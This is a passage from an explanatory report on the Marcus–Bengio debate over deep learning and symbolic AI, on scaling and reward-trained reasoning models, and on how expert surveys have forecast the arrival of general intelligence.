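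Much of the disagreement was about what "deep learning" meant. Marcus used the term for the kinds of network then in common use, and Bengio used it for a research programme that could absorb new techniques. During the debate Bengio discussed networks that could pass variables by name, which Marcus recognised as a standard symbolic technique. Marcus would call such a network a hybrid, while Bengio would still call it deep learning. In MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, Marcus recalled Bengio saying that deep learning only had to be neurologically based, which would cover almost any learning system inspired by the brain. The two went on arguing online for days, and Marcus's post of 1 January had "terminology" in its title.

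Marcus and Bengio disagreed about how a machine should reason. Marcus expected that any robust system would have some mechanism for assigning values to variables and operating on them. Bengio expected that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" in a very different way from classical AI, with human-like limits, such as handling only a few levels of nesting. He would be wrong if reliable reasoning turned out to need a separate symbolic program. They also disagreed about how much to build into the machine. Marcus wanted frameworks for time, space and causality, while Bengio preferred more general assumptions.

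### What scaling achieved

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers found a simple relation between computation and a language model's error in predicting text. If L is the error and C is the computation used in training, then:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11%, and a thousand times as much by about 29%, if the model and its training text grow together. This supported Sutton's view, but it didn't show when a model would be able to do a simple task such as counting frogs.

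GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Marcus and Davis tried 157 prompts on it, many chosen for their difficulty, and judged fewer than half of the answers successful. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a September 2021 report by a Stanford-based panel, still described AI as "very far from human abilities" in understanding causes, drawing analogies and common sense. It suggested that machines might never gain common sense without closer contact with the physical world. But by 2023 GPT-4, trained mostly on text, could handle problems like the one about the frogs.

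Later models therefore refuted Marcus's prediction, at least if it meant that structured models of the world have to be built in. A network can also form such models during training. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

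But a model that forms this way may be poor. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Marcus was wrong that GPT-2's failures would persist without built-in models, but his worry about reliability was justified.

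### Reasoning trained by reward

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. It averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that usually answered immediately.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in January 2025. Its model, R1-Zero, wrote several attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made the steps in the better attempts more likely. R1-Zero learned without human examples of reasoning, and its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer answers and go back over its work.

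Bengio had called for something close to this in 2019, when he proposed using attention and reinforcement learning to achieve slow, verbal reasoning inside a neural network. In the Financial Times in November 2024, he wrote that OpenAI's advance led him and many colleagues to think AI might be about to reach human-level reasoning. The advance did not obviously use his proposals for discovering causes. Sutton could also cite the result as support for his view, since the method was general and improved with more computation.

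Lake's diagnosis has held up in a looser form. In 2021 the program EfficientZero reached a median of 109% of the human score on 26 Atari games after two hours' play on each. Like MuZero, it learned a model of the game and searched inside it, so model-building did speed up learning, even without built-in intuitive physics. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard Transformer on a stream of small artificial languages, and it learned to combine new words about as systematically as people do. Lake had considered this ability a missing ingredient, and the experiment showed that suitable training could supply it.

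GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are even closer to the Frostbite challenge, although Astra, unlike DQN, has had a vast amount of training before it starts each game.

### Tools and proof checkers

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind announced in January 2024, is good evidence for the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted. Adding a point or line that the problem does not mention often helps to prove a geometry theorem. A language model suggests these additions, and a symbolic program deduces everything that follows from them. Of 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic program solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model's help.

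In July 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" hybrid AI, because both could write and run programs while working on a problem. xAI had reported that tools raised Grok 4's score on a very hard general exam from about 25% to 39%. But the tools included web search, which mainly supplies facts rather than symbolic reasoning. The models had also learned when to use a tool, whereas Marcus and Davis had planned to design the reasoning system first.

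Strong evidence for Bengio's side came the same month. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal checker. AlphaProof had used a formal language to win silver a year earlier, but the new results showed that this symbolic component was unnecessary at this level. Formal checking is still valuable for deciding whether to believe a proof, as with OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026.

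### Did scale suffice, or did developers add the missing parts?

R1-Zero provides some evidence for both sides. Its network stayed the same size during reinforcement learning, so a larger network cannot explain its improvement on the exam. But when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a model with 32 billion weights instead of 671 billion, that model reached only 47%. This suggests that reinforcement learning worked much better on a network that was already large and capable, although the comparison is not exact because the two models had also learned from different text.

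People who think scale was enough can point out that the additions were general methods that use more computation, and that nobody had to program in a theory of objects or causes. Their opponents can reply that larger models trained only to predict text had not learned to reason reliably, and that people had to devise a different kind of training. Both claims are true. The evidence is clearly against the view that developers had to build in common sense by hand, and also against the idea that a larger GPT-2 would have been enough.

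In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, so he does not regard them as a simple vindication of his essay. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Bengio's concerns have shifted toward safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, which works on what he calls "scientist AI". Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* describes its aim as honest, reliable prediction. It also reports that another speaker on the same panel wanted new architectures to handle both continuous and symbolic representations.

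Most of the breakthroughs Russell thought were missing have at least partly arrived. Language models have a great deal of common sense, agents break long tasks into steps, and reasoning models adjust how long they think. Cumulative learning has made the least progress. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it does not build up expertise over months of work as a scientist does. Sutton's main complaint in 2025 was similarly that language models do not keep learning from what happens to them.

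## How far off did general intelligence look?

Researchers who agreed about what machines lacked could still disagree by more than a century about when machines would have it. In two surveys and a book of interviews from around 2019, most placed general intelligence several decades away, but their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

### The surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, ran with three collaborators in May and June 2016. They invited researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them, or 21%, responded. Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey called high-level machine intelligence.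 The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061.

Earlier surveys had mostly produced dates between 2035 and 2050, but some had used an easier target. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the exercise with a newer group, most of whom answered in September and October 2019. They analysed forecasts from 296 researchers. This time, machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would reach this level by 2060.

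The predicted date had hardly moved in three years, although the target was now easier. If people took the wording literally, they had become slightly less confident. The researchers also asked people from the 2016 survey the original question again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in a group that small the change could be due to chance.

Forecasts for most single tasks moved earlier, although forecasts for general intelligence did not. Of the 18 tasks in both surveys, the 2019 group expected 13 to come sooner than the 2016 group had. The date for a machine-written bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two kinds of forecast.

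For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI to name the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. Five declined, and most of the other 18 wanted to stay anonymous, according to his chapter on the results, published by Packt. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average guess as 2099. Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. Leaving out Brooks would lower the average only to about 2093. Since several people expected human-level AI within 20 years, others must also have given very late dates.

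| Survey | What machines had to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| Ford, 2018 | Reach human level | 2099 (average guess) |

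### Why two wordings gave different dates

The first two rows of the table come from the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every job, and the second group's date was 77 years later. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for jobs should have been the same or earlier.

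AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives more detail on how this happened. Before answering the occupation question, people estimated dates for several specific jobs. The figures below are unadjusted median answers from people asked to name the year with a 50% chance.

| What machines could do | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Drive trucks | 10 |
| Sell goods in shops | 13.5 |
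| Perform surgery | 30 |
| Do AI research | 50 |
| Do one of the last jobs that machines will take over | 100 |
| Do every occupation | 90 |
| Do every task (asked directly) | 40 |

Answers to the direct question put machines that could do everything ten years earlier than machines that could do AI research. The list of jobs probably made people think of difficult cases, while "every task" was abstract enough for them to picture a generally capable machine and overlook the hardest things it would have to do. That would be a reason to trust the later dates more. But people who concentrate on one difficult job may also forget that a machine able to do the others could help automate it.

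A smaller change in the question also affected the answers. People asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years, but people asked for the chance that it would happen within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in 2019. Nobody knew which version produced better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged them.

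The method of combining answers also affects the date. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rose over time, and then averaged the curves. If three people put the chance by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, so the combined date is 2050, even though two of the three think it will probably take longer. Zhang and colleagues used a method less sensitive to extreme answers and got 2058 from the 2016 data instead of 2061.

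Where respondents had studied made a larger difference than either of these choices. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers. The surveys are good evidence that researchers were very uncertain, but much weaker evidence that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in any particular decade.

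### Hassabis and Hinton in 2018

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, told VentureBeat at the NeurIPS conference in December 2018 that there was "still much further to go", but he gave no date. That month, his company's StarCraft program beat a top professional for the first time. He said games were fairly easy in some ways because it is clear how each move changes the position. The real world is much harder to predict, and so harder to plan in. He added that no system could efficiently transfer what it had learned in one field to another.

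Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objected in the same article that reinforcement learning had to train huge networks on rare and uninformative rewards. More computing could make up for this, but he thought researchers needed better ideas. He expected AI to take over routine work without replacing people, and said that a system trained to drive would be a disaster on a first date. VentureBeat said in its headline that general intelligence was "nowhere close to being a reality", a stronger claim than any it quoted from Hassabis.

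### What did the contrast imply about timing?

Machines were beating people at games that had once seemed to require general intelligence, but chess gave strong reason to doubt that this meant general intelligence was near. More than twenty years after Deep Blue, its successors still only played board games. The 2019 survey also suggests that few researchers saw the victories as a sign of general intelligence, because wins in Go, poker and StarCraft had not brought their general forecasts any closer. Far broader systems did arrive within a few years, so anyone who had predicted rapid progress because of AlphaGo would have been partly right, but mostly for the wrong reason, since those systems grew out of language models. The game programs' main contribution came later, when developers used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

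Researchers more often made the opposite argument, that general intelligence was far off because existing systems were narrow. In 2016, 74 researchers told AI Impacts what they thought people most misunderstood about AI. Thirteen said people underestimated how far away general intelligence was at the current rate of progress, and nine said people underestimated the distance to general or open-ended abilities. Only two thought people overestimated how far off strong AI was.

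Hassabis was right that what the game programs learned transferred little to other tasks. But that implied a long wait for general intelligence only if later systems had to develop from those programs or would be just as narrow. GPT-2, which could attempt tasks it had not been trained for, appeared two months after his interview. Hinton had praised the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2, in the same article. By 2023 a single model could do a great many of the things that had been missing. The argument failed as a guide to how soon machines would become broad, but a date around 2060 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could still prove right, since no machine can do that in late 2026.

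Comparing what machines can and cannot do shows how much is missing, but predicting when they will reach human level also requires a rate of progress. AI Impacts tried to estimate this rate by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. If an area covered 10% in six years, the remaining 90% would take another 54 years at the same speed. But 67% of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% said the first half, so a constant speed was a poor assumption.

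This third position has held up best for general intelligence. It goes too far if it means that knowing the field didn't help anyone predict anything, because researchers did reasonably well on some nearer-term questions.

### How did the forecasts for single tasks turn out?

The 2016 survey included forecasts for 32 tasks, and Levermore (2023) checked them in February 2023. He judged that researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be possible by then and that ten were. Several cases were debatable, and he thought the true number could be from seven to 15.

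He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of this quantity over all the forecasts:

(probability given − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have risen to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything to take two-thirds as long.

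Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well, which seems right for the overall pace. His evidence that they also knew which tasks would come first is weaker. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsened the score from 0.21 to 0.31, but he tried only one shuffle. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in advance, though the researchers' forecasts together implied a similar one. Levermore's method also rounded many of their probabilities down, which may have hidden some skill.

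The table compares some of the 2016 forecasts with what happened.

| Task | 50% chance by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a person | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
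| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Done by November 2025, according to DeepSeek |

Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and games. The finding on games depends on how strictly one reads the tasks. He counted Atari as not done, while Zhang and colleagues counted Agent57's result as a success. By their calculation, the 2016 group had expected such a result in late 2033. The 2019 group, answering only five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, expected it in 2024.

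The largest error in the table became clear after Levermore's check. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best student. That was about 24 years ahead of the 2016 forecast, though the 2019 group had already brought the date forward by 29 years. The 2016 group also forecast 2059 for a machine that chooses which theorems to prove and routinely proves ones good enough for top journals. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 do not clearly meet that description, because people supplied most of the questions and many proofs still need checking, but they come far closer than the 2059 forecast would suggest.

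In 2016 researchers expected a machine to match the best Putnam students only about 11 years before high-level machine intelligence. They may have assumed, as Newell did about chess, that a machine would need broad abilities to do so well. Today's models are much broader than Deep Blue, but a model can outscore every student at the Putnam and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

### The dates people give now

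AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the whole series.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 were released in that period, then moved 12 years closer in the year after ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, so a small sample cannot explain the change. Researchers seem to have revised their views after seeing broad systems work, and little in their earlier forecasts suggested that such systems were coming.

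Hassabis changed his view at about the same time. In May 2023 he said general intelligence could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade, away", according to AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO*. OODA Loop's *AI that can match humans at any task will be here* reports a later estimate of five to ten years.

The wording of the question still affects the forecasts. In the December 2024 survey, the forecast date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task. Portfolio reports that the researchers could not fully explain the gap.

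Experts disagree widely even about a single achievement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous math questions, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The median expert also expected AI to become comparable to a "technology of the century". Neither forecast gives a date for general intelligence, so neither can be used to confirm or contradict AI Impacts' date of 2042.

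The dates also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited authors from six academic publications and conferences, and thought its 2024 sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Having too few of them could make the dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at those companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys can also attract people who are optimistic about their field, which could make the dates earlier.

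Forecasts are much earlier under easier definitions. Scott Alexander, who in 2019 called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence, defines it as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives this a 50% chance by 2034. He expects perhaps another ten years to pass before AI actually does half of those jobs.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about general intelligence, defined as AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said such AI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of the researchers must expect that breakthrough within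 five years or believe it has already happened.
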